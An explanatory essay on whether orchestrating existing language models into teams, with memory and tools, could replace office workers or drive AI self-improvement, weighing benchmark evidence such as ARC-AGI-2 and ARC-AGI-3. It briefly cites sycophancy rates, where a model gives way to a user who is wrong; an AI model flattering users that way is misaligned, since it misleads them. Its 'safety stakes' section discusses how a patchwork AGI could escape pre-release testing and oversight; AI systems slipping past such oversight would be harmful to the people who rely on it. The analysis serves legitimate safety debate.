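# Could existing AI models, combined into teams, improve themselves or replace most human jobs?

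## The claim and why it matters

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text. Developers can connect several such models, give them tools such as web search and somewhere to keep notes, and have them work together on one task. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a well-organised team of existing models could do most office jobs, or build better AI, without any new scientific discovery.

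The engineer and essayist Daniel Miessler (2025) made the simplest version of the argument in *We have Enough AI for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with a person's range of abilities. Miessler saw one race to make models smarter and another to build systems that coordinate them, and he held that the second no longer depended on smarter models. He argued that 2024-generation AI, built into a cohesive system, would match or beat people on a wide range of knowledge work even if all progress on the models stopped the next day. He expected this by late 2025 or during 2026, and by 2028 at the latest.

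A few days earlier, in *Functional vs. Technical AGI*, Miessler (2025) had defined "functional" AGI as a system that can replace a knowledge worker from 2022, one that can go through onboarding, join calls, write reports and change direction when the project does. He does not care whether 319 separate models are running behind the scenes, because either way a person does not get the job. In *Why We'll Have AGI by 2025-2028*, Miessler (2023) had already reasoned this way, pointing to ant colonies and companies, which can do more than their members, and sketching a customer-service department staffed by tiers of AI agents. He also thinks the bar is low, remarking in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* that a system need only be good enough to replace a bad worker.

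Tim Dasey, a consultant, reached a similar view in *Why AI Teams Will Outpace AI Giants and Make Us All Managers*, published in November 2025. He argues that people underrate the risk to their jobs because they judge AI by a single chat window. He writes that organising existing AIs would be enough to displace workers. His main example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI demonstrated in August 2024. One agent proposed ideas, and others designed the experiments, wrote the code, analysed the data and wrote the paper. Dasey says that none of them could have done the job alone. But he doesn't compare the team with a single agent that had the same tools and budget, so the tools or the model could explain the result rather than the teamwork.

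Miessler now thinks his prediction has more or less come true. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) says he is "85% sure" that AGI arrived in July 2026 as Claude Tag, a product from the AI company Anthropic that lets office workers hand tasks to a model inside the chat program Slack. He based this on the documentation and a webinar, and the employee replaced in his example is imaginary. Even if this mid-2026 product replaced half of an office, that would not show that the models of 2024 could have done so.

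### The basic terms

A team of AI agents could divide up the work of writing a market report. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a very similar example. Agent A receives the request and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

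Each agent runs on a *model*, a trained neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *fixed model* is one whose weights stay the same during the work. On its own, a model only turns text into more text. It processes text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of the computation used. A model becomes an *agent* when software runs it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. *Scaffolding* is all the software around the model, including its instructions, tools and memory. *Orchestration* means dividing work among several models or agents, passing information between them and combining their results. *Recombination* means building a more capable system from existing models using only scaffolding and orchestration.

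A *verifier* is anything that checks whether an output is right, and the team above lacks one. A small program could recompute every total in the report, another model could compare each sentence with the filing behind it, or a person could read the final draft. These checks catch different errors. The program, for example, would catch every wrong total but no wrong interpretations.

Tomašev and colleagues say the team in their example has a capability that no member has. This is true of the agents they describe, because each has a different tool. It is much less obviously true of the underlying model, since one agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter would have every ability on the list. The interesting question would then be whether four agents do the job better than one.

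### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. A job or a research project divides into parts.
2. For every part, there is an existing model that can do it.
3. When a part comes out wrong, a verifier catches the error.
4. The parts fit back together at a cost in time and computation that does not eat up the gain.

The usual arguments for teams give these premises general support. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the benefits of teams specialisation (each agent gets the instructions and tools for one kind of work), parallel work on independent parts, and redundancy (a second agent checks or re-derives the first agent's result). Dasey would split writing a report among a researcher, an outliner, a drafter, a critic and a polisher. For high-stakes work, he suggests a group of agents that argue from opposed positions, though he admits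 this is slow and expensive.

Making one premise easier to satisfy can make others harder. Dividing the work into smaller parts makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, since each part is less demanding for the model, but it also adds handovers, where information can be lost. Dasey concedes that if a job is divided too finely, the team spends more effort moving information around than doing the work. Longer chains also create more opportunities for errors to arise and compound. The proponents therefore need to show that all four premises hold under a single way of dividing the work, not just that a model can do each part in isolation.

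Another difficulty with premise 1 is that some of a job may not appear on any list of its parts. Dasey describes a team of agents writing a blog post, in which one optimizes for search keywords, another for brevity and a third for nuance. He says they produce a mediocre compromise unless a person ranks the goals. By his account, then, the team does less than the whole job. Such teams may still displace many people if one manager with a team of agents does what ten employees did before.

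### Strong and weak versions

People use the same slogan for two different claims. The strong version is that recombining fixed models is enough. The weak version is that known methods are enough, including training new models. In his 2025 essay, Miessler makes the strong claim without hedging, since he supposes that model progress has stopped. His 2023 essay is less strict. He writes that customer-service agents "will be trained" for a region and a language, which is an example of the weak version if it means adjusting weights.

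This slide is common, and the most mathematical defence of AI teams shows how it happens. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare one general learner with a set of specialists behind a router, a component that sends each input to the right specialist. Suppose there are $K$ kinds of task and $N$ training examples. In their analysis, the single learner's error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the whole input space. The routed system's error shrinks in proportion to $K \cdot N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the most complex task and is much smaller than $D$. To halve its error, the single learner needs $2^D$ times as much data, while the specialists need $2^d$ times as much. With illustrative values of $D = 30$ and $d = 10$, the single learner needs about a billion times as much data and the specialists about a thousand times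 as much.

The gap is enormous, but it comes mostly from the assumptions. The router makes almost no mistakes, and only the routed system is given the structure of the problem. More importantly, each specialist learns its task from its own share of the $N$ examples, so Liao and colleagues are comparing two ways of *training* AI. Whether or not their result supports the weak version, it doesn't support the strong version.

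Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, make a more careful argument in their report *From AGI to ASI*. Even if the best models stopped improving, they argue, using them would keep getting cheaper. If costs fell fourfold each year, a rate they call conservative, a workload that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that today's AI can do only at great expense would become cheap. This is close to the strong version of the claim, but falls short of it in two ways. First, they expect that many tasks may still require people, who would then limit how fast the work gets done. Second, part of the saving comes from more efficient algorithms, which can mean training a new, cheaper model to reach the same score. Hardware improvements alone, which they put at 1.5 times a year,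 would cut costs by a factor of about 58 over ten years, compared with about a million at the full rate.

The claims about replacing jobs and improving AI are also separate, and either could be true without the other. To replace an office worker, a system must handle dozens of ordinary tasks, most of them undemanding, as well as an average employee does. Improving AI involves a narrower range of research and engineering work, but the system must do it at least as well as the specialists who do it now. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements, is harder still because each round of gains must help produce the next without the gains dying out. Fixed models can do this only by improving their scaffolding. If a team of them trains a successor that joins the work, the strong version of the claim no longer applies.

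### What would count as a breakthrough

Much of the disagreement is over the phrase "new breakthrough". A workable definition is a change in how people build or train models that goes beyond today's methods. A better prompt or a larger training run using existing methods would not count.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) describes three rival camps. Supporters of scaling think current designs may be enough, given more computation and data. A second group would keep the same models but train them on longer chains of reasoning. A third, for which Chang cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, wants to build instead on world models, which are learned simulations where an agent can try out actions and see what follows. This third group thinks no arrangement of language models will be enough, because premise 2 fails for some parts of the work however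 finely they are divided.

Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, accepts that language models are insufficient but denies that they are a dead end. He thinks they need a layer of control above the model that steers it toward relevant knowledge, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, records commitments, and decides when a group of agents should settle on a conclusion or refuse to give one. He argues that more training on reasoning does not supply this layer, and cites a rise in sycophancy (giving way to a user who is wrong) to 11.4% for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

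Chang's layer is software around a model, so by the definitions above it is scaffolding and counts as recombination rather than a breakthrough. But if making such a layer reliable takes years of research, calling it mere engineering obscures the discovery involved. The history of the field does not settle the matter either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small changes, with a few large advances such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. People who count only the large advances as breakthroughs can say that these are rare and progress seldom waits for one, while people who also count the small changes can say that progress has depended on new ideas every year.

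Miessler (2026), in *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI*, separates "soft" AGI, a product that imitates general ability well enough to replace workers, from "hard" AGI, which learns as generally as a person does. He thinks the two sides mostly talk past each other. This explanation is fair for the argument about jobs, but it helps less with self-improvement, where it matters a great deal whether the system can learn something nobody has taught it.

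### Where the idea comes from

The idea that intelligence might consist of many limited parts is decades old. Marvin Minsky began developing it with Seymour Papert in the early 1970s and published *The Society of Mind* in 1986. He described the mind as a society of simple processes, which he called agents, each mindless on its own. The members of today's AI teams, by contrast, are broadly capable even on their own.

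K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) moved the idea from psychology to industry. He argued that general capability would come from a growing range of AI services, each with a bounded task and some coordinating others, so no single system would need to be a general agent. Recursive improvement would happen across the whole research and development process as its tasks were automated one by one. Because these services would include developing and training new services, his proposal fits the weak version. He also expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

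Zaharia and colleagues introduced the engineering term "compound AI systems" in 2024 for systems that tackle a task with multiple interacting components. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, adopts that definition and notes its overlap with "multi-agent systems". It also explains why these systems can't be trained like an ordinary neural network. Standard training works backwards through a network and adjusts every weight a little, but it cannot pass through a search engine or a written prompt. Developers therefore improve compound systems in other ways. For example, they can have one model write feedback on another's prompt or propose a new layout for the team, neither of which requires changing any weights.

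The most developed research version of the claim is the *patchwork AGI hypothesis* of Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They propose that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of them generally intelligent, that pass tasks to whichever member has the right skill or tool. Their reason is largely economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, which creates demand for cheaper specialists, and shared communication standards let the specialists find and use one another. People might fill some of the gaps. If the network sets the goals and hires a person only for a narrow task, they would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. They report no experiment that supports the hypothesis. Many of their specialists are also fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular job, so their argument only partly supports the strong version of the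 claim. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contains a related conjecture that as the underlying models converge in ability, competition will shift to the quality of orchestration.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the boldest claim of this kind. They think that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and that the next will come from billions of people and AI agents working in shifting combinations. But their best evidence concerns single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like an internal debate as they work, and that amplifying this debate improves accuracy on hard problems. This behaviour grew stronger when developers trained models by rewarding correct answers, so the finding is about what training produces, which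 again favours the weak version. Evans and colleagues also expect people to remain part of these systems, so they do not predict a world without workers.

*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, by the scientist Petter Holme, is a friendly but sceptical reply. Holme observes that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and suggests that the two might at present cancel out. He distrusts analogies with human society, though he admits to using one himself, and promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. His suggestion that the two cancel out is also a conjecture, with no measurement to support it. His objection to analogies is harder to dismiss, and it applies equally to Miessler's ants and companies. A company outperforms its employees partly because they know different things and make different mistakes, which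 may not be true of ten copies of one model.

### The safety stakes

If the strong version is right, AI would keep becoming more capable even if the training of new models stopped, because anyone with access to existing models could keep improving the scaffolding. Miessler expects his functional AGI to arrive even if regulation freezes model progress. A pause on training would still remove one source of progress, but existing models would remain in use, and nobody could withdraw those whose weights developers have published.

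Safety testing would also be harder. Tomašev and colleagues note that most methods for making AI safe assume a single powerful system from a single developer, who can measure its abilities and add safeguards before release. A patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival, or it could arrive suddenly through a better orchestration framework, with no new model to test. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Responsibility would be hard to assign too, because many agents and owners would have contributed to any one outcome.

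Drexler drew nearly the opposite lesson from a similar picture. He thought that separate services with bounded tasks would be easier to inspect and control than one general agent, though he also listed many risks they pose. The disagreement is largely about who combines the services. Drexler had in mind developers who build and test each product deliberately, and Tomašev and colleagues agree that such developers could add safeguards as they build. But they worry about a network that nobody designed as a whole. If only the weak version is right, regulators would have an easier job, because new capability would still depend on training, which produces a new model that someone can examine before it is used.

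## How models are combined and where the gains come from

A team of agents can beat a single agent for several reasons. It usually uses more computation, it can pick the best of several attempts, it can use models that are good at different things, and it can keep material from one subtask out of the input for another. If most of the gain comes from extra computation, a single agent given as much computation might do just as well.

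### The main arrangements

Take a question that needs several steps, such as which river runs through the birthplace of the architect who designed a certain museum.

*Routing* is the simplest arrangement. A router, often a small classifier, picks one model from a pool to answer each question. This only helps if the models have different strengths and the router can predict from the question which model will answer it best.

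In a *pipeline*, a planner splits the question into ordered steps: identify the architect, find the birthplace, find the river. One worker handles each step and passes a short message to the next, and a final model writes the answer. If the first worker names the wrong architect, the later steps are wasted because they start from the wrong person.

In *sampling and selecting*, several models each answer the whole question, or one model answers it several times with some randomness. A selector then picks one answer by counting votes, asking another model to judge, or running an outside check. In *debate*, two models answer independently and criticise each other's answers, then a third model reads everything and decides.

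Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the best-known example of a *lead agent with subagents*, the Research feature of the Claude models. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's query and saves the plan to memory, because the software cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then gives each subagent an objective, an output format and limits on its task. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then either orders more research or writes the report, to which a separate agent adds citations.

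People design most of these arrangements by hand. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to design them. The Conductor, developed mainly at Sakana AI, is a small language model with 7 billion weights. It reads a question and writes three lists: the subtasks, the model that gets each one, and the earlier results that each model may see. For one programming problem, it had one model devise an algorithm and another write the code. During training, it earned a reward of 1 if the last model's answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if the software could not read the lists. Training used 960 problems and two graphics processors.

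The Conductor's workers, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, stayed fixed. Because the orchestrator is newly trained, the system strictly supports only the weak version of the claim, but the orchestrator's training was tiny compared with the workers' training.

### More computation

Anthropic tested its research system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents. On an internal set of research questions, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to identify every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by splitting up the work, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

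The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) makes the same calculation and attributes many of the improvements from teams to the extra tokens.

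Anthropic largely agrees, saying that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. Its evidence comes from a different test, BrowseComp, which measures how well agents find obscure information online. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a single agent with four times the tokens would have matched the team. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7. The gain from upgrading came from training.

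Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran the equal-budget comparison on simpler tasks. They set the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, for a single agent and for five kinds of team. All of them answered questions that require chaining several facts together. This table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

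| Arrangement | 1,000 thinking tokens | 10,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Debate | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Parallel roles (two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic) | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Pipeline | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Sampling with a judge | 33.3% | 42.0% |

Splitting a small token budget among workers leaves each one too few tokens to reason with. When the budget is large, three of the teams match the single agent but don't beat it. Most of the teams did beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning.

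The budgets were upper limits, and the single agents often used far less. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 on average when working alone. In a pipeline, it used roughly twice as many and still did worse. Tran and Kiela also cite a controlled study by Kim and colleagues in which teams helped less as the underlying models improved.

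These findings are compatible with Anthropic's result because Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools. Subagents can divide up the work of compiling a list of several hundred board members, but they have little to do in parallel on a question that fits into a sentence or two.

### A clean context for each subtask

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team's agents pass to each other. If the agents produce those messages from $C$ alone, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

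$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a document can lose information about the answer but can't create any. It follows that an ideal reasoner with the whole context makes no more errors than one who sees only the messages.

Unlike an ideal reasoner, a real model can overlook a fact in a long or messy input. The inequality also doesn't cover a subagent that runs its own searches, since what it finds was never in $C$.

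Tran and Kiela tested when a team might outperform a single agent by corrupting the context of a small model, Qwen3-30B, and comparing a single agent with a pipeline. The single agent still did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the pipeline was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent did better throughout. This last test most resembles notes from other subtasks piling up in an agent's input, so it is some evidence against the idea that clean contexts are a large benefit in themselves.

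Teams have a further advantage when the material is too long for one context. Anthropic's subagents can together read more than one context can hold, and each returns only what the lead agent needs. Epoch AI argues that using the same number of tokens in a single context would have required long-context abilities that the models of 2025 lacked. In such cases the effect of the extra computation is hard to separate from the effect of clean contexts, because the models can use the extra tokens well only if the context is divided. Subagents also work in parallel, which Anthropic says cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. That speed is valuable even if the answers are no better.

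### Differences between models

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue for mixing different models in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, because diverse groups explore more possible solutions and keep pursuing unpopular hypotheses for longer. For example, most medical researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers for decades, and the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived because a few dissenters kept working on it.

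Singer and Garzino Demo rely partly on a mathematical result by Hong and Page (2004), in which a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual solvers. But the result assumes that every solver can tell which of two solutions is better, so the group never replaces a good answer with a bad one. That assumption may not hold for a team of language models.

The usual test case is Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Several different models answer the same question, and another model combines their answers into one. Li and colleagues responded in 2025 with Self-MoA, which keeps the design but draws every answer from the best model. They found that this usually beat the mixture, because adding weaker models tends to lower the average quality of the answers.

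Nielsen and colleagues got a similar result when they used Mixture-of-Agents as a baseline for the Conductor. They capped every worker at 4,096 output tokens with minimal reasoning. The mixture averaged 62.1% over four benchmarks, below the 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, even though it made eight model calls per question. RouterDC, a trained router, scored 52.4%. The setup put Mixture-of-Agents at a disadvantage, because the pool included some weak models and the experimenters chose the combining model at random.

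With the same workers and the same cap, the Conductor reached 72.4%. It had learned, for example, to have Gemini and Claude plan solutions to programming problems before GPT-5 wrote the final code. It also beat resampling on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 93.1% against 91.6% for a majority vote over five Gemini samples, with fewer than half the tokens. So a mixture can beat repeated samples from one good model, provided the orchestrator has learned to use the differences between models.

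How much this is worth depends heavily on the workers' budgets. Giving Gemini five times the output limit raised its average to 67.6%, which closes about two-fifths of the gap to the Conductor. With full reasoning budgets for every model, the Conductor's lead over the best single worker on the same four benchmarks falls from 8.2 points to 1.1. (Some of those scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a lead.)

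Across the seven benchmarks that Nielsen and colleagues ran with full budgets, the Conductor averaged 77.3% and GPT-5 averaged 74.8%. Using the best single model for each benchmark would have averaged 75.8%, so about 1 point of the Conductor's 2.5-point lead could have come from choosing the right model for each benchmark, without any teamwork.

### Selection among attempts

Even one model gives different answers when the arrangement around it changes. On Tran and Kiela's harder questions, with the cap at 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone correctly answered 124 that it got wrong in the pipeline, while the pipeline correctly answered 72 that the model got wrong alone. The model scored 33% alone. A perfect selector choosing between the two answers to each question would have scored 39% without a better model or new attempts.

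The hard part is building the selector. For a question about an architect's birthplace, checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. Some other tasks have a built-in partial check, and recombination has produced its most impressive results on these.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid within two guesses. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, although the average human test-taker scores about 60%, according to The Decoder.

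The first big gain from recombination came from the start-up Poetiq. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, verified that Poetiq's system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes the system as a loop of generating, criticising, refining and verifying, built on off-the-shelf models with no retraining. The puzzles suit such loops because they come with worked examples. Software can run a candidate program on these examples and reject it if the output is wrong, although a program that passes every example can still fail on the new grid.

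*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a system that generates up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Some attempts treat the grids as text, some treat them as pictures, and others write a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each reads all of them, along with their reasoning, and ranks its top two. A points system turns the rankings into the final guesses. The system scored 72.9%, the highest verified result when ARC Prize announced it on 3 February 2026.

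| System | Verified score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $31 |
| Land, using all three models | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land puts his lead over the best standalone models at 18.7 points, naming GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%. His own table shows that the second score came from Poetiq's system. The fairer comparison is with GPT-5.2, the strongest model he used, which his system beat by 20 points at about twenty times the cost. The true multiple is probably lower, because failed calls to OpenAI's servers inflated his bill. On the public puzzles, the same system cost $19.69 per task, about ten times as much as GPT-5.2.

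Land also published the full record of his run on the public puzzles, so it is possible to see roughly where the gain came from. The run covered 167 test grids:

- For 144 of them (86%), at least one attempt was right.
- Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120 (72%).
- The judges' selections raised this to 127, and in one further case they assembled a correct answer from several wrong attempts.
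- For 17, a correct attempt existed but the judges passed it over.

Most of the improvement over a single model therefore seems to come from making many varied attempts, and a simple vote among them would have achieved it. The judges added about five percentage points and accounted for 13% of the system's cost. In one case, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, but the judges included the only correct attempt in their two guesses. Even perfect judges choosing among these attempts would have scored only 86%.

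Mixing models accounted for only part of the variety, since GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts, Gemini 3 made seven and Claude Opus 4.5 made one. Changing how a model worked on the puzzle mattered a lot. Of the 130 grids that got all 29 attempts, 6 were solved only by picture-based attempts and 7 only by programs. Land also tried using different models as judges, but three copies of GPT-5.2 did better. He could not afford to rerun the system with each part removed, so how much each model contributed is uncertain.

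People had to do new research to get most of these gains from fixed models. Land spent several months on his design and found that iterative refinement, the core of Poetiq's method, made his results worse because it reduced the variety of the attempts. ARC Prize notes that the refinement systems it has seen are specific to one domain. Poetiq later reported 75% with GPT-5.2, though not on the official test set. The Decoder mentions an observer who objected that the approach may not transfer beyond the benchmark.

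New models soon overtook both systems. By the time ARC Prize announced Land's result, GPT-5.2 alone was within about a point of Poetiq's 54%, at a sixteenth of the cost. Within days, an upgraded version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, up from 45.1% for an earlier preview. Later models have passed 90%. Land had submitted his system on 15 December 2025, so combining existing models achieved his score roughly two months before a commercial product beat it.

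This fits the weak version of the claim better than the strong one. Recombining fixed models improved scores, but most of the gain from 31% to over 90% came with new model releases. Land expects stronger models to raise his design's score but narrow its lead over the best of them.

Some of the newer models' progress may reflect familiarity with this kind of puzzle, which complicates the comparison. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code correctly in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned the code, which suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data.

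The line between a model and a team is also less clear than it looks from the scores. Deep Think does far more computation per puzzle than an ordinary model. On one puzzle it used 138,000 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro used 96. ARC Prize expects general refinement methods to move "behind the API", into the products AI companies sell. Epoch AI expects developers to train models to coordinate copies of themselves instead of relying on hand-written instructions. If so, each new release will combine better weights with better orchestration, and outsiders will find it harder to tell how much each contributed.

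## Adding memory, tools and learning around a fixed model

Outsiders can measure the effect of memory, one part of the scaffolding, by running the same model with different kinds of memory. A fixed model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything it appears to remember is text that software has put back into its *context*, the input it reads before each reply. Contexts have a size limit, so on a long job the software must leave something out.

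### Substitutes for memory

The crudest way to stay within the limit is *truncation*, in which the software deletes the oldest messages. For example, an agent that tidies the transcripts of a weekly podcast may no longer have an editor's corrections from the first episode by the time it reaches the tenth.

*Compaction* replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The summary can keep a rule such as "spell out numbers below ten" but may drop the reason for a decision. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel complains that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out why they had made it.

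*Retrieval* keeps the full record outside the context and lets the agent search it. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tests a minimal version of this on puzzle games. The software writes the agent's actions and the resulting boards to a log file, which the agent searches with text patterns or short programs. The log loses nothing, but the agent has to know what to look for. The transcript agent would find the right correction by searching for a guest's unusual surname, but its searches might never turn up the editor's general dislike of long sentences.

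A *skill library* stores methods instead of events. When a method works, the agent saves it as instructions or a program and loads it again for similar tasks. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that does this while playing Pokémon. It started with no memories or ready-made tools, but the software let it store memories, write reusable skills, set up subagents and refine its own prompt as it played.

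*Code execution* lets a model calculate exactly and run simulations. One agent in the *PRO-LONG* experiments wrote its theory of a game as a program, then wrote a script that replayed every logged action to check whether the theory predicted the recorded boards.

These methods supply storage, facts and exact computation well, but they can only hold what text or code can express. Employees also get better with practice at things they couldn't write down, and saved text or code does little to reproduce that improvement.

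### One model, two harnesses

The cleanest comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets a few possible actions and no instructions, and must work out the rules and even the goal by experiment. If the AI finishes a level in $a$ actions and a typical successful person needs $h$, the score for that level is

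$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

On the benchmark ARC Prize released in March 2026, an AI that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. The four leading models ARC Prize listed at the release scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for a much newer model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. This table gives the score of each run and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars:

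| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the better run also cost less. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

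An earlier experiment suggests why the difference is so large. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company describes looking into the poor results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded all private reasoning after each move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games went from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

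Astra's results mostly fit this explanation. Its score depended heavily on how much it was set to reason before each move in the Standard harness, but hardly at all in the adapter. The exception is the bottom row, where reasoning effort was set to "none". There should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

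ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If each model ran with its own company's memory software, a difference between two scores could come from either the model or the software. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this minimal interface.

ARC Prize has another reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it had researchers build them around three public games and then tried them on the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither of these games was among the three the researchers had worked on, so the 97.1% looks like a gain that did carry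 over.

The Provider Adapter isn't built for games, and OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex. The 99.9% figure is therefore more relevant to the strong version of the claim, which concerns what a fixed model can do with good general-purpose scaffolding. However, OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation. The Standard harness removed something Astra had learned to use, and the adapter restored it, which is a weaker result than adding an ability from outside.

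The new weights also mattered a great deal. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, so TNW's title overstates the harness's role. Sol had much the same memory features when it scored 38.3%, although on a different set of games, so the features evidently work far better with a stronger model.

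Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The harness follows the PRO-LONG design, with a log file, search tools and the ability to write and run code, and the agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. If the result holds up, it would be better evidence for the strong version, because outsiders would have taken an existing model to a nearly perfect score without changing its weights. However, Strands Agents is a software maker reporting on its own product, and the public set also has 25 games, so the score may come from those. To show how little a public score proves, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

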